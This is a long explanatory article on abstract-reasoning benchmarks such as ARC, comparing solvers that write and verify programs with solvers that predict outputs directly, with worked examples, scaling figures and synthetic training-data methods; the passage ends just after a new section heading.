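# Program Induction and Direct Output Prediction in Reasoning Solvers

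## Problems with a hidden rule and two kinds of solver

In a few-shot rule problem, a solver receives a handful of worked examples, called demonstration pairs, each made up of an input and the output that an unstated rule assigns to it. The solver must then produce the output for a new input, called the test input. Such problems appear in intelligence tests and in spreadsheets, where a user types two or three reformatted entries and expects the software to fill in the rest of the column.

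Artificial intelligence (AI) systems solve these problems in two main ways. A program solver writes a function that reproduces the demonstration pairs, then runs it on the test input. A direct solver predicts the output from the demonstration pairs and the test input together, without writing a function. Researchers now usually call the first approach induction and the second transduction, although both words have older, less consistent uses. Most of the evidence comparing the two comes from one family of puzzles.

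### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) in 2019. In an accompanying paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how well it performs a skill it has trained for. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, shown as colours. A task has two or more demonstration pairs, with a median of three. The solver must construct the whole output grid for each test input, and it gets two attempts. Only an exact match counts, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). An output with 899 of its 900 cells right therefore scores the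 same as an empty one. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only the notions of objects, counting and simple geometry that children acquire early.

ARC-AGI-1 consists of 1,000 tasks, most of which involve a single transformation, such as objects falling to the bottom of the grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but tests composition, with tasks that involve several interacting rules, steps that depend on the previous step's result, or rules that apply differently in different contexts. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) also wanted tasks that resist exhaustive search. Entries to a 2020 Kaggle competition had together solved 49% of ARC-AGI-1's private evaluation tasks, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs. Any comparison on ARC-AGI-2 therefore uses tasks that the designers chose partly to defeat brute-force search,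 which is one crude kind of program solver.

ConceptARC tests whether a solver that can handle a concept in one form can also handle it in another. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) chose 16 concepts, including "sameness" and "inside and outside", and wrote ten tasks for each, with three test inputs per task. They allowed three guesses per test input, as the 2020 Kaggle competition did, which slightly inflates their percentages compared with scores based on two guesses.

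*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the demonstration pairs with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. The player isn't told the goal and has to explore, work out how the game responds, and infer what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with a person. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula squares the ratio of human to system actions, so a system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 earns 1% for the level. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and on the earlier versions are not comparable, but all of them have risen fast. Alberto's July 2026 newsletter post, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports scores above 90% for that model on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the newer model on the interactive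 version.

### A small example

A problem with three numbers in place of a grid shows most of what matters:

- (2, 7, 4) gives 7
- (1, 9, 3) gives 9
- (8, 2, 5) gives what?

"Take the largest" fits both demonstration pairs and gives 8. "Take the middle element", meaning the number in second position, also fits both and gives 2. A less natural rule, "Take the largest odd number", fits as well and gives 5, so the demonstration pairs alone do not rule out any of the three numbers in the test input. Any solver's answer therefore depends on a preference among rules that it had before seeing the problem.

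Suppose the designer's intended rule was "take the largest". Then "take the middle element" is an unintended rule, because it fits the demonstration pairs but relies on a different pattern. In this case it gives the wrong answer. If the test input had been (3, 8, 5), both rules would have given 8, and exact-match scoring would have marked a solver that used the unintended rule as correct.

### What each solver computes

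The formal definitions in current use come from *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Here, x_train stands for the inputs of the demonstration pairs, y_train for their outputs, x_test for the test input and y_test for the output the solver has to find.

Induction means finding a function f such that

f(x_train) = y_train

and then answering f(x_test). The equation says that f turns every demonstration input into its own output. Li and colleagues trained a neural network i(f | x_train, y_train, x_test) that assigns probabilities to programs in the language Python. At test time they draw a fixed number of candidate programs from the network, run each on the demonstration inputs, throw away every program that gets any output wrong, and pick at random among the rest.

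On the three-number problem, the network might propose "first number plus five". That gives 7 for the first pair but 6 for the second, so the filter removes it. Suppose 40 candidates survive, of which 30 compute `max(x)` and ten return `x[1]`, the second element in Python. A random pick gives 8 three times in four, and a majority vote gives 8 every time. The ten `x[1]` programs are false-positive programs, since they reproduce every demonstration pair but fail on the test input. The filter cannot catch them because it checks programs only against the demonstration pairs. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of spreadsheet problems, makes the same point, calling consistency with the examples necessary but not sufficient.

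Transduction skips f. A network t(y_test | x_train, y_train, x_test) assigns probabilities to outputs, and the answer is the most probable output:

ŷ_test = argmax over y of t(y | x_train, y_train, x_test)

Grids have far too many possible outputs to score one by one, so Li and colleagues approximate the maximum with beam search, which builds the output piece by piece and keeps only the few most probable partial outputs at each step. On the three-number problem, the network might assign a probability of 0.7 to 8, 0.25 to 2 and the remainder to other numbers. It then answers 8 without stating a rule. Many direct solvers first go through test-time training, which updates the network's weights, or a small set of added parameters, on the task's demonstration pairs. Here the network would train briefly on (2, 7, 4) and (1, 9, 3), with their answers, before receiving (8, 2, 5).

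The two networks also learn from different targets. Li and colleagues train the program writer to give high probability to the program that generated a problem, and the direct network to give high probability to the right output. So the program writer needs training problems with known programs, while the direct network needs only inputs and outputs.

ARC allows two attempts, which makes the ambiguity less of a problem for both kinds of solver. Either one can submit 8 and then 2, and would be at risk only if a third rule were also plausible.

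In practice, the larger difference is that a program solver can check whether a program fits the examples, while a direct solver has no equivalent check. On a hard task, however, the program solver may find no program that fits, whereas the direct solver always gives an answer. One could hide the first pair and ask the network to predict its output from the second, but a correct prediction would not show that the network treats (8, 2, 5) in the same way. A program applies the same procedure to every input. Li and colleagues use this difference in a simple ensemble, a system that combines the answers of several solvers. They take the program solver's answer if any candidate program passes the filter, and the direct solver's answer otherwise.

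The strict filter can fail when training pairs contain errors. While testing ARC-AGI-2, its designers found wrong cells in a few training pairs, errors that the human testers had ignored. A program solver that requires f(x_train) = y_train would have rejected the intended rule on those tasks, because that rule does not reproduce the errors. The designers corrected the cells they found, so ARC is now close to an ideal setting for the filter, unlike data that people type by hand.

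The two definitions are also closer than the notation makes them look. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, observe that a method which predicts an output for any input has already defined a rule, at least implicitly. In their view, the practical difference is whether the system extracts the rule and stores it. Running a direct solver on all 1,000 triples of digits and recording its answers would produce a table, which is a function. This is infeasible for ARC because there are 10^900 grids of the full size. A program can also depend on the test input. The program writer in *RobustFill* does not receive x_test, but the one used by Li and colleagues receives it along with the demonstration pairs and could in principle tailor a program to it.

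### Conflicting vocabulary

The term "transduction" is older than ARC. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, contrasted it with induction in books of 1995 and 1998. In *Learning by Transduction*, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) define it as inference from particular to particular, which means using labelled cases to guess the label of a new case without looking for a general rule. In their experiment, they separated handwritten 2s from handwritten 7s using 800 labelled images, trying both labels on each new image to see which fit better with the rest. The older sense also covers nearest-neighbour methods, which label a new case by its resemblance to known ones, and it requires neither a neural network nor a small number of examples.

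Authors disagree about which familiar algorithms are transductive. Li and colleagues list support vector machines, a standard classification method, as transductive, while Gammerman and colleagues present their transductive method as a modification of the support vector machine.

*Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (2011) restates Vapnik's formal set-up, in which the learner receives labelled examples together with a batch of unlabelled points and has to label exactly those points. In this sense, "transductive" can describe a training process that has already taken in the test tasks, even if the trained system then produces a program. Readers who find the word in a recent ARC paper have to check whether it describes how the system answers or what the system had access to beforehand.

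The term "induction" is especially confusing because one important paper uses it for predicting outputs directly, not for writing programs. Devlin and colleagues studied problems such as working out what "April" becomes if "January" becomes "jan" and "February" becomes "feb". Their "neural program synthesis" model writes a program in a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose operations are built for one kind of problem. Here the program takes the first three letters and makes them lowercase. Their "neural program induction" model produces "apr" one character at a time without writing a program. They call this induction because they think the network induces a latent program, one that exists only inside the network. Li and colleagues later described the same experiment as a comparison of induction with transduction, using "induction" for the model that writes programs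 and "transduction" for the one that predicts outputs directly. Vahdati and colleagues call the ARC tasks themselves "program-induction tasks", regardless of who or what solves them.

| Source | Name for writing a program or rule | Name for answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues | neural program synthesis | neural program induction |
| Gammerman and Vovk, after Vapnik | induction, then deduction | transduction |
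| Li and colleagues | induction | transduction |
| Chollet and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2024* | program synthesis, or "induction" | transduction |

"Program solver" and "direct solver" avoid the trouble, since each name says what the system produces.

### What is in dispute

Program search dominated ARC for its first years, and in the 2020 competition no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. Solvers that predict outputs directly began to score above zero in late 2023, when Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman pioneered them, and researchers soon noticed that the two kinds of solver solved noticeably different tasks. Earlier, Devlin and colleagues had found that the solver that writes programs was stronger on their spreadsheet problems, though the margin depended on the scoring method. Li and colleagues found that two solvers of similar strength got different tasks right. They consider this odd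 because both networks could in principle represent the same mapping, and so should converge with unlimited training data.

The split may still be a symptom of small networks and limited training. Li and colleagues compared 8-billion-parameter networks from 2024, and much stronger systems now exist. They also tested only ARC tasks and close relatives of them. They expect their method to suit problems whose rule somebody could write as code, which fits ARC much better than it fits judging an essay or reading a face.

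The remaining dispute is more about human oversight than about scores. An overseer who sees the program `x[1]` can object, before it runs on any further case, that the rule should depend on size rather than position, whereas one who sees only the answer 2 must already know the right answer to object. If the test input were (3, 8, 5), the answer alone would not reveal the mistake, because both rules give 8. It is an empirical question how much of this advantage remains when the program is a hundred lines long or the overseer has no clear idea of the intended rule, and a high benchmark score does not settle it.

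## The case for writing a program and running it

The argument for program solvers is that a learner should first explain the data and only then predict. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman says he had a language model (a network trained to continue text and code) write Python functions instead of grids because he could check the functions against the demonstration pairs. Li and colleagues add that a program solver can use these pairs to score every explanation it tries, so it can turn extra computing time into better answers.

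Programs also run exactly, and people or systems can save them for reuse. `max(x)` correctly returns the largest of three numbers or three thousand, and a function that finds the largest object in one puzzle can be stored in a library and used in the next.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a language model is a store of small programs absorbed from human writing, and a prompt fetches one and applies it. Such a model can become very skilled at what its training covered, but it cannot adapt to anything new. GPT-3 scored 0 on ARC and GPT-4o reached 5%, well below what plain enumeration of programs had achieved years before. A search that assembles a new program for every task would escape this limit, but the argument has since weakened. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, credit newer models that reason at length before answering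 with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The case for programs now rests mostly on checking, exactness and search.

### From a thousand samples to one answer

Suppose the network writes 1,000 functions for the three-number problem, where the right answer is 8. Each function is sampled separately, so different interpretations of the pairs appear roughly in proportion to the probability the network assigns them. The solver runs every function on the demonstration pairs, with a time limit because some of the code never stops, and discards the 960 that crash or get a pair wrong. On the test input, 31 of the remaining 40 output 8 and the other 9 output 2. A majority vote therefore gives the right answer, while picking one of the 40 at random would be right 77.5% of the time. The solver counts outputs instead of comparing code because the same rule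 can be written in many ways. For example, `max(x)`, `sorted(x)[-1]` and a five-line loop that finds the largest number all count as votes for the same output.

Voting strengthens whatever preference the network already has. If the counts had been reversed, with 9 programs giving the correct answer, 8, and 31 giving 2, a random pick would have been right 22.5% of the time, but the vote would always have been wrong. Drawing 100,000 samples would not have helped, because the shares would have settled around the same values. ARC allows a second attempt, which would have been correct here because 8 would still have come second.

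Programs that fail the filter can also vote. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) run all their candidate programs on the test input and score each output grid by the summed accuracy of the programs that produced it. A program that reproduces two of three demonstration pairs adds two thirds of a vote. This yields an answer even when no program reproduces every demonstration pair, and should make the solver less fragile when a pair contains an error.

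### A small language or all of Python

The first successful ARC solvers searched a domain-specific language, trying combinations of operations such as "select the largest object", "mirror" and "fill the holes". Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, built such a language to generate training puzzles. A program in the first version selects one object by one of 50 criteria, applies one of 48 operations to its shape and draws the result in one of 27 ways, under one of two conventions for which cells count as touching. That makes 50 × 48 × 27 × 2 = 129,600 programs, few enough to run every one on a task's demonstration pairs. One family in the second version adds one or two further operations on the shape, which raises the count to 88.4 million, and running every program is no longer practical.

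Many of these programs are also redundant. Nguyen and Trinh ran 89,600 candidates from the larger language, no two with the same code, on a fixed set of probe inputs. Of these, 5,705 behaved exactly like another program, and 29,423 more differed from another program only by a rotation or reflection.

A small language allows a thorough search with little computation on puzzles whose rules it can express. Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, describe a program search over objects that solves 83.1% of 1D-ARC, a simplified one-dimensional version of the puzzles, and beats GPT-4 there with a tiny fraction of the computation. The same solver scores only 3.0% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. A search cannot find a rule that its language cannot express, however long it runs. Eric Pang, in the write-up of his own ARC system, reports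 that an earlier language with 77 handmade operations scored 4.5% on the public evaluation tasks. He also objects that a good score from a handmade language is hard to interpret, because the designer may have chosen operations that already contain the solutions. For example, the winner of the 2020 Kaggle competition solves 39% of the public validation tasks, but Li and colleagues exclude it from fair comparison because its designer had looked at those tasks.

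Python can express any computable rule, but enumerating Python programs is hopeless because nearly all short strings of symbols are broken code or do nothing useful to a grid. Language models made the search practical by putting most of their probability on code that a programmer might plausibly write. Li and colleagues supplement Python with a library of helper functions for tasks such as extracting objects and detecting symmetries. The model can use the library or ignore it, whereas a domain-specific language allows only its own operations. However, sampling Python programs is not exhaustive. Trying all 129,600 programs in a domain-specific language establishes whether any of them fits, but a Python program that fits may still exist after 10,000 samples have failed.

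### What more samples buy

If each sample has probability p of being a program that fits, the chance that at least one of B samples fits is

1 − (1 − p)^B

If one in 1,000 sampled programs fits a task, 384 samples include a fitting program about 32% of the time, 2,048 samples about 87%, and 20,000 almost always. If only one in 10,000 fits, those rates fall to about 4%, 19% and 86%. A task whose fitting programs are ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many samples for the same chance of success. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly across these powers of ten, each tenfold increase in samples solves a similar number of new tasks, so the score rises with the logarithm of the number of samples.

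In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC task and repair the wrong ones. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that Greenblatt's performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Accounts of the run differ. ARC Prize gives 2,048 programs per task and a score of 43%, Trelis gives a score of about 50%, and Pang puts the number of programs at around 8,000.

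With the network fixed, Li and colleagues found that the share of tasks solved rose with almost every increase in the number of samples. Their headline scores also rose, from 18.78% of the 400 public validation tasks with 2,048 samples to 38% with 20,000 samples and a vote, although the second network had also trained on far more synthetic problems. To fit the limits of the Kaggle competition, they cut the number of samples to a few hundred programs (the paper gives both 336 and 384), and the program solver's score fell to 14% on the public validation tasks and 4% on the private test set. Sampling alone cannot explain the drop from 14% to 4%, because the number of samples was the same in both runs. Their direct solver also scored lower on the private tasks, 18% compared with 32.25%, so those tasks were probably harder for networks with this training.

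Sampling more programs also raises the chance of finding one that fits the demonstration pairs by accident. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the samples that fitted the pairs were false positives of this kind. About half of these came from problems where most of the fitting programs were correct, so a majority vote would have removed them. A vote could not be relied on to remove the other half. These figures cover one family of 8-billion-parameter networks on ARC-AGI-1, and only the tasks where at least one program fitted, so the rate for harder tasks could be quite different.

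Logarithmic growth also depends on a condition that ARC only partly meets. According to ARC Prize, accuracy keeps rising with compute as long as the search has an external verifier that contains the answer. The demonstration pairs do not contain the answer to the test input, so a search can find a program that fits the demonstrations for every task and still get some test outputs wrong.

### Revising programs that fail

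Independent sampling wastes information because it discards a program that gets 98 of 100 cells right along with one that crashes. Evolutionary program search uses that information by showing the language model a failed program, its output and the correct output, and prompting it for a corrected version. Corrected versions that score well become the starting points for the next round.

In Berman's 2024 system, Claude Sonnet 3.5 writes up to 500 functions per task over several generations. The solver ranks them first by how many demonstration pairs they reproduce completely and then by how many individual cells they get right, and the best ones become parents. Ranking alone can lose useful ideas. For example, if 30 functions solve the first two pairs and one other function solves only the third, keeping the ten best discards the only function that solves the third pair. Berman therefore also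 wrote prompts that combine several parents, chosen so that every pair is solved by at least one of them. The system scored 53.6% on ARC-AGI-1, then the record on the public leaderboard.

To test whether the generations mattered, Berman gave two versions 200 model calls each on 60 training tasks. One generation of 200 functions solved 42 tasks and four generations of 50 solved 45, a difference that could easily be luck. Pourcel and colleagues provide firmer evidence from 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where they compared the two strategies at a much larger budget. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 5.63% of the tasks with 6,000 independent samples per task, and 14.25% with 3,000 samples and 3,000 revisions. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 12.88% to 25.25%. Their search mostly revises programs that already reproduce many pairs, but a bonus keeps it trying others.

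Revision also has a limit, and the smaller model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts. Pourcel and colleagues raised that limit with SOAR, a system that trains the model on its own search. A program that fails its task still correctly solves a different puzzle, one whose outputs are those the program produces, so SOAR can train on failures as well as successes. After several rounds, including some on the test tasks without their answers, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 36.25%. Pooling the programs of five models gave 52%.

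*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes a pipeline in which several copies of a language model describe the pattern in words and another writes a program from the descriptions. Turning off revision after failed examples lowered the score by only 0.75 percentage points. Letting the program writer request a new analysis of the pattern when its program kept failing raised the score by 9.75 points. Correcting details seems to help when the program is nearly right, as Berman saw in the tasks that his later generations solved, but it does little for a program built on the wrong idea.

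Pang's 2025 system carries programs from one task to the next. It starts with an empty library, works through 1,000 training tasks, and stores the best program it finds for each. Some calls failed, so the library ended up with 538 programs. On a new task, the solver scores every stored program on the demonstration pairs, puts two good ones in the prompt, and asks the model for a better one. With ten calls per task, it scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 at $2.56 per task. Pang estimates from the number of programs and the price of a single call that Berman's first system cost about $29 per task and Greenblatt's $400. He acknowledges that he also had a newer model, so the library accounts for only part of the difference.

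The table compares the score of a model on its own with its score inside a program search.

| System and test | Model | Model alone | With program search | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, ARC-AGI-1 | Grok-4 | 66.7% | 77.1% | $2.56 |
| Pang, ARC-AGI-2 | Grok-4 | 16.0% | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| Moghe and Chin, ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.5% | 67.25% | $0.62 |
| Poetiq, ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 54% | $31 |
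| Imbue, ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 |
| Imbue, ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 |
| Imbue, ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 |

The $3.97 figure comes second-hand from a thread by Kellogg (2025). Chollet and colleagues report that ARC Prize verified the result of Poetiq, a company that wraps commercial models in a refinement loop. The last three rows come from *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), in which the AI company Imbue reports its own scores on public tasks. Another company, Confluence Labs, claims 97.9% on the same tasks at $11.77 per task, also with programs written by language models. Public tasks may have leaked into a model's training data, which would inflate both columns.

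The searches also use far more computation than a single answer, so we can't tell from the gains how much writing code helps by itself. Search did still help strong models. Imbue's method raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by only 7 points, but that eliminated 59% of the model's failures, compared with 42% for Gemini 3 Flash and 25% for Kimi K2.5.

Berman switched from Python to plain English for his second system because, as he reports in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, the transformations in ARC-AGI-2 were often too complex to express elegantly in code and led to unwieldy, brittle programs. The new system evolves English instructions, which other copies of the model carry out on the grids. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. English instructions can be checked on the demonstration pairs, but a model has to interpret them each time, so they lack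 the exact execution that makes programs attractive. Imbue later made the same switch and found that it greatly increased cost without significantly improving performance. The results may differ because Imbue used a different model, since a model that is better at programming can write a complicated rule without producing brittle code.

When ARC-AGI-2 was new, program search had no special advantage on its composed rules. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every family of methods, including program synthesis. Pang's score fell from 77.1% to 26.0%.

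### How much a fit with a few examples proves

All these solvers trust a program largely because it reproduces a few examples, which critics can fairly call weak evidence. Imbue itself describes the tasks as "heavily under-constrained". In one ARC-AGI-2 task, all three demonstration inputs have a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line that stops short of the edge, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line can reproduce all three demonstrations but fail on these test inputs.

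Grids constrain programs more than the three-number problem suggests. Nguyen and Trinh give a median input size of 361 cells for the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, and most outputs have the same shape as their inputs. A program that solves three such pairs has matched about a thousand cells, although many of those matches are trivial because the rule leaves most of the grid unchanged. This is probably why Li and colleagues found a false-positive rate of only 9%. Nguyen and Trinh likewise find that a program checked on the demonstration pairs supplies a high-precision second answer on ARC-AGI-2.

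Voting is the most common further safeguard. In the pooled run that scored 52%, at least one program had produced the right output on 57.25% of the tasks, so the weighted vote missed it on about one in eleven of those. Moghe and Chin chose among only five programs per task by their accuracy on the demonstration pairs, and achieved about 95% of the score that a perfect choice would have given. In both cases, more failures came from having no correct program than from choosing the wrong one, which suggests that better search would help more than better selection.

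A solver can distinguish more programs in a vote by comparing them on additional inputs. "Take the largest" and "take the middle element" both return 8 on (3, 8, 5), so their votes are pooled, but on (5, 1, 8) they return 8 and 1. *Semantic Voting* (2026) describes a method for general programming problems that runs the candidates on generated inputs, groups those that behave identically, and returns the shortest program from the largest group. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) instead selects the program whose outputs agree most, on average, with those of the others. Neither method needs correct answers for the extra inputs, but suitable inputs are hard to find for ARC because a random grid rarely contains the objects that a rule acts on. Li and colleagues also note that a good input for one function is unlikely to work for another.

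Choosing the shortest program follows the old preference for simple explanations. It helps reject programs that just list the demonstration inputs and return the memorised output for each. Imbue bases 3% of a program's score on simplicity, measured by hard-coded constants and colours and overall length, and reports that simpler programs have a "slightly better chance" on the test inputs. The effect is small partly because length depends on the language. In Python, `x[1]` is shorter than `max(x)`, so always choosing the shortest program would give the wrong rule on the three-number problem.

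Holding out a demonstration pair would be a more direct test. The solver would write its program from two pairs and check whether the program predicts the third, which a memorised list could not do. But with only two pairs to work from, the solver may miss the intended rule. Imbue and Pourcel et al. both show the model every pair. Holding out a pair also works only if the remaining pairs determine the rule. Nguyen and Trinh build their synthetic tasks to have roughly this property, accepting a task of six pairs only if each rival rule on a shortlist is wrong on at least two of them. Whichever pair is hidden, another still rules the rival out. ARC's designers did not construct their tasks that way, and "take the middle element" would pass a held-out test on either pair of the three-number problem.

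Apart from the votes, these safeguards mostly ignore the test input, which sometimes contains the information needed to identify the right program. Imbue bases 7% of a program's score on a language model's judgement of how well the program generalises to the test inputs, which can penalise the program that looks for red. But the judge has the same few examples as the program writer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports tasks where the judge failed to choose an available correct candidate, tending to favour the majority interpretation. In one of these tasks, the demonstration pairs show water flowing downwards, and the test input adds walls that block the flow. A program can reproduce all the demonstration pairs without handling walls, and a hundred such programs would outvote the one that does handle them.

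## Training program writers on human descriptions of rules

A program search finishes sooner when its language model assigns the intended rule a high probability. Researchers have tried to raise that probability by giving models human descriptions of rules, either in a prompt or as training data.

### How people explain a puzzle in words

In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) collected such statements with a two-player game based on 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. One player, the describer, sees the demonstration pairs and writes instructions in three parts: what to expect in the input, how large the output grid is, and how to make the output. The other player, the builder, sees only the instructions and a new input, and has to draw the output. The describers also had to build the output themselves, and the researchers discarded the descriptions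 of those who failed. The final analysis covers 323 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.

The resulting dataset, LARC (Language-complete ARC), has at least one working description for 354 of the 400 tasks, or 88%. This measure is generous because a description counts as working if just one builder succeeds with it. Describers passed their own check only about 75% of the time, and builders drew the right output only about 50% of the time. Describers could also read earlier verified descriptions of the same task, so they did not always have to work out the rule from scratch.

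The descriptions resemble code in some ways. Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions and found loops ("keep going until"), conditions and operations on sets of similar objects, although nobody had asked the describers to think like programmers. About half of the phrases referred to objects, and three quarters of those described where the objects were.

Human descriptions differ from code in vocabulary and purpose. The successful descriptions contain 642 different words, even after the researchers merged all colour names, numbers and pronouns, whereas the domain-specific language they built for the same tasks has 103 operations. The descriptions also include phrases that set the scene and phrases that let the builder check the result, each about as common as direct instructions. One check reads "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other".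 For the three-number problem, a describer might write, "You will see three numbers. Give back the biggest. Your answer should be one of the numbers you started with." Only the middle sentence corresponds to `max(x)`. The last could help a builder who had misread the task and added the numbers notice the mistake.

Program synthesizers could do little with human descriptions in 2021. Acquaviva and colleagues, who called their results "comically bad", trained a synthesizer on 200 tasks and tested it on 183 others, with 12 minutes of search per task and three guesses. It solved 18 tasks with the demonstration pairs alone and 16 when the human descriptions were added. It reached 22 only after they also trained it on artificial descriptions, made by replacing every operation in random programs with a short English gloss. With the descriptions alone, which is what the human builders had, no version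 solved more than one task.

The researchers blame their programming language and the translation of descriptions into code. They kept adding operations to the language and still could not guarantee that it covered every task. Their system also assumed that each phrase paraphrases a piece of code, so it misread phrases that set the scene or described checks. If a better system had used the descriptions to narrow 103 operations down to the ten that mattered, the number of five-step programs would have fallen from about 11.6 billion to 100,000. The researchers also tried Copilot, an early code-writing assistant, on seven tasks. Only seven of its 70 programs were valid, none was correct, and many used operations that did not exist. Copilot had never seen this private language, so the trial was a poor test of whether a language model can turn a description into code.

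### From 100 seeds to 400,000 problems

Li and colleagues name LARC as the inspiration for the descriptions in their own training data, but they attached each description to working Python. They began with 100 handwritten files, called seeds, each of which solves one ARC training task. A seed contains an English comment that names the concepts and describes the rule, a function that carries out the rule, and a second function that generates random new inputs. A seed for the three-number problem would look like this:

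```python
# concepts: comparison
# description: The input is three different digits.
# To make the output, return the largest.
def transform(x):
    return max(x)

def generate_input():
    return random.sample(range(10), 3)
```

The input generator is there because language models are bad at writing out large grids without mistakes. It is easier for a model to write code that draws a symmetric pattern and covers parts of it with black rectangles than to type all 900 cells of the grid.

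The pipeline then shows a language model several seed descriptions and prompts it to write more in the same style, mixing and altering their ideas. The model might combine "return the largest" with a seed about odd and even numbers to produce "return the largest if the first number is even, otherwise the smallest". Next, the pipeline finds the seeds whose descriptions are most similar to the new one, gives a language model their code and a library of helper functions, and prompts it to write both functions for the new rule. Finally, the pipeline runs the new generator, applies the new rule to each input and stores the results as input-output pairs.

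Simple filters remove problems whose code fails to run or yields fewer than four pairs, whose grids exceed 30 cells in height or width, or whose rule gives different outputs for the same input. They also remove problems in which every output equals its input. Another check renumbers the colours and tests whether the rule still behaves the same way, because nobody could see the pattern in a grid if the program added colour codes together. No filter tests whether the pairs are enough to identify the rule, so some training problems may be as ambiguous as the three-number one.

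Each finished problem can train both kinds of solver. The program writer learns to produce the whole solution, giving the concepts and an English description of the rule before it writes any code.

Li and colleagues first made sets of 100,000 problems. They then tested their models on the training tasks, wrote 60 more seeds for tasks that the models still failed, and generated 200,000 problems from all 160 seeds. Their largest set, of 400,000, combines these with the earlier problems and 100,000 examples from ReARC, a collection of handwritten programs that generate new inputs for the ARC training tasks. ReARC has no English descriptions and uses its own small language, and Li and colleagues used its examples only for the direct solver.

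### More problems and better descriptions

With the number of generated problems fixed at 40,000, Li and colleagues found that increasing the number of seeds from 25 to 50 or 100 did not significantly improve either solver. With 100 seeds, both solvers improved as the number of generated problems rose from 20,000 to 100,000. The researchers suspect that each seed introduces a few basic concepts and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones. If so, other fields could use the method with about a hundred worked examples and plenty of computation. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three seed counts, one benchmark and networks that solved at most about 15% of the tasks. The 60 later seeds also targeted known weaknesses, and varying only the number of seeds cannot show how much a well-chosen seed helps.

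The quality of the descriptions had a much larger effect. In the first 100,000 problems, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, wrote both the descriptions and the code. Li and colleagues then had the stronger GPT-4 write the descriptions and left the code to GPT-4o-mini. On the 400 public validation tasks, the program solver's score rose from 11.07% to 18.78%, or about 31 more tasks, while the direct solver's rose from 13.50% to 15.25%, or seven more.

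They attribute the improvement to richer and more varied problems, but do not establish why the program solver gained so much more than the direct solver. One plausible reason is that the program solver's target text includes the descriptions, whereas the direct solver sees only grids. Better descriptions may also have led GPT-4o-mini to write cleaner programs, which only the program solver learns from. Training the program solver on the same problems with the comments removed would help to separate the two explanations.

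The direct solver gained more from additional training data. Without test-time training, it scored 19.25% after training on the 200,000-problem set and 29.125% after training on the largest one. The extra data included the ReARC examples, which suggests that a direct solver can learn a good deal from grids without any English text.

ARC is meant to test learning from a few examples, so training on 400,000 problems may seem to defeat its purpose. Li and colleagues reply that their true training data is the 160 seeds, and that the generated problems are more like dreams, in which a learner rehearses variations on what it already knows. But when they switched to GPT-4 to write the descriptions and kept the same seeds, the program solver improved by more than two thirds. This weakens their defence, because some of what the solver learned must have come from GPT-4, which was trained on a vast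 amount of human writing.

Generated puzzles have remained useful since then. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 Kaggle competition, scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks, which Chollet and colleagues credit to its heavy use of synthetic data together with test-time training. According to NVIDIA, whose researchers built the system, long chains of reasoning did not fit into the competition's time limit. The team therefore used large models beforehand to design puzzles in stages, then trained smaller, faster models on them.

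### English or Python as the language of the rule

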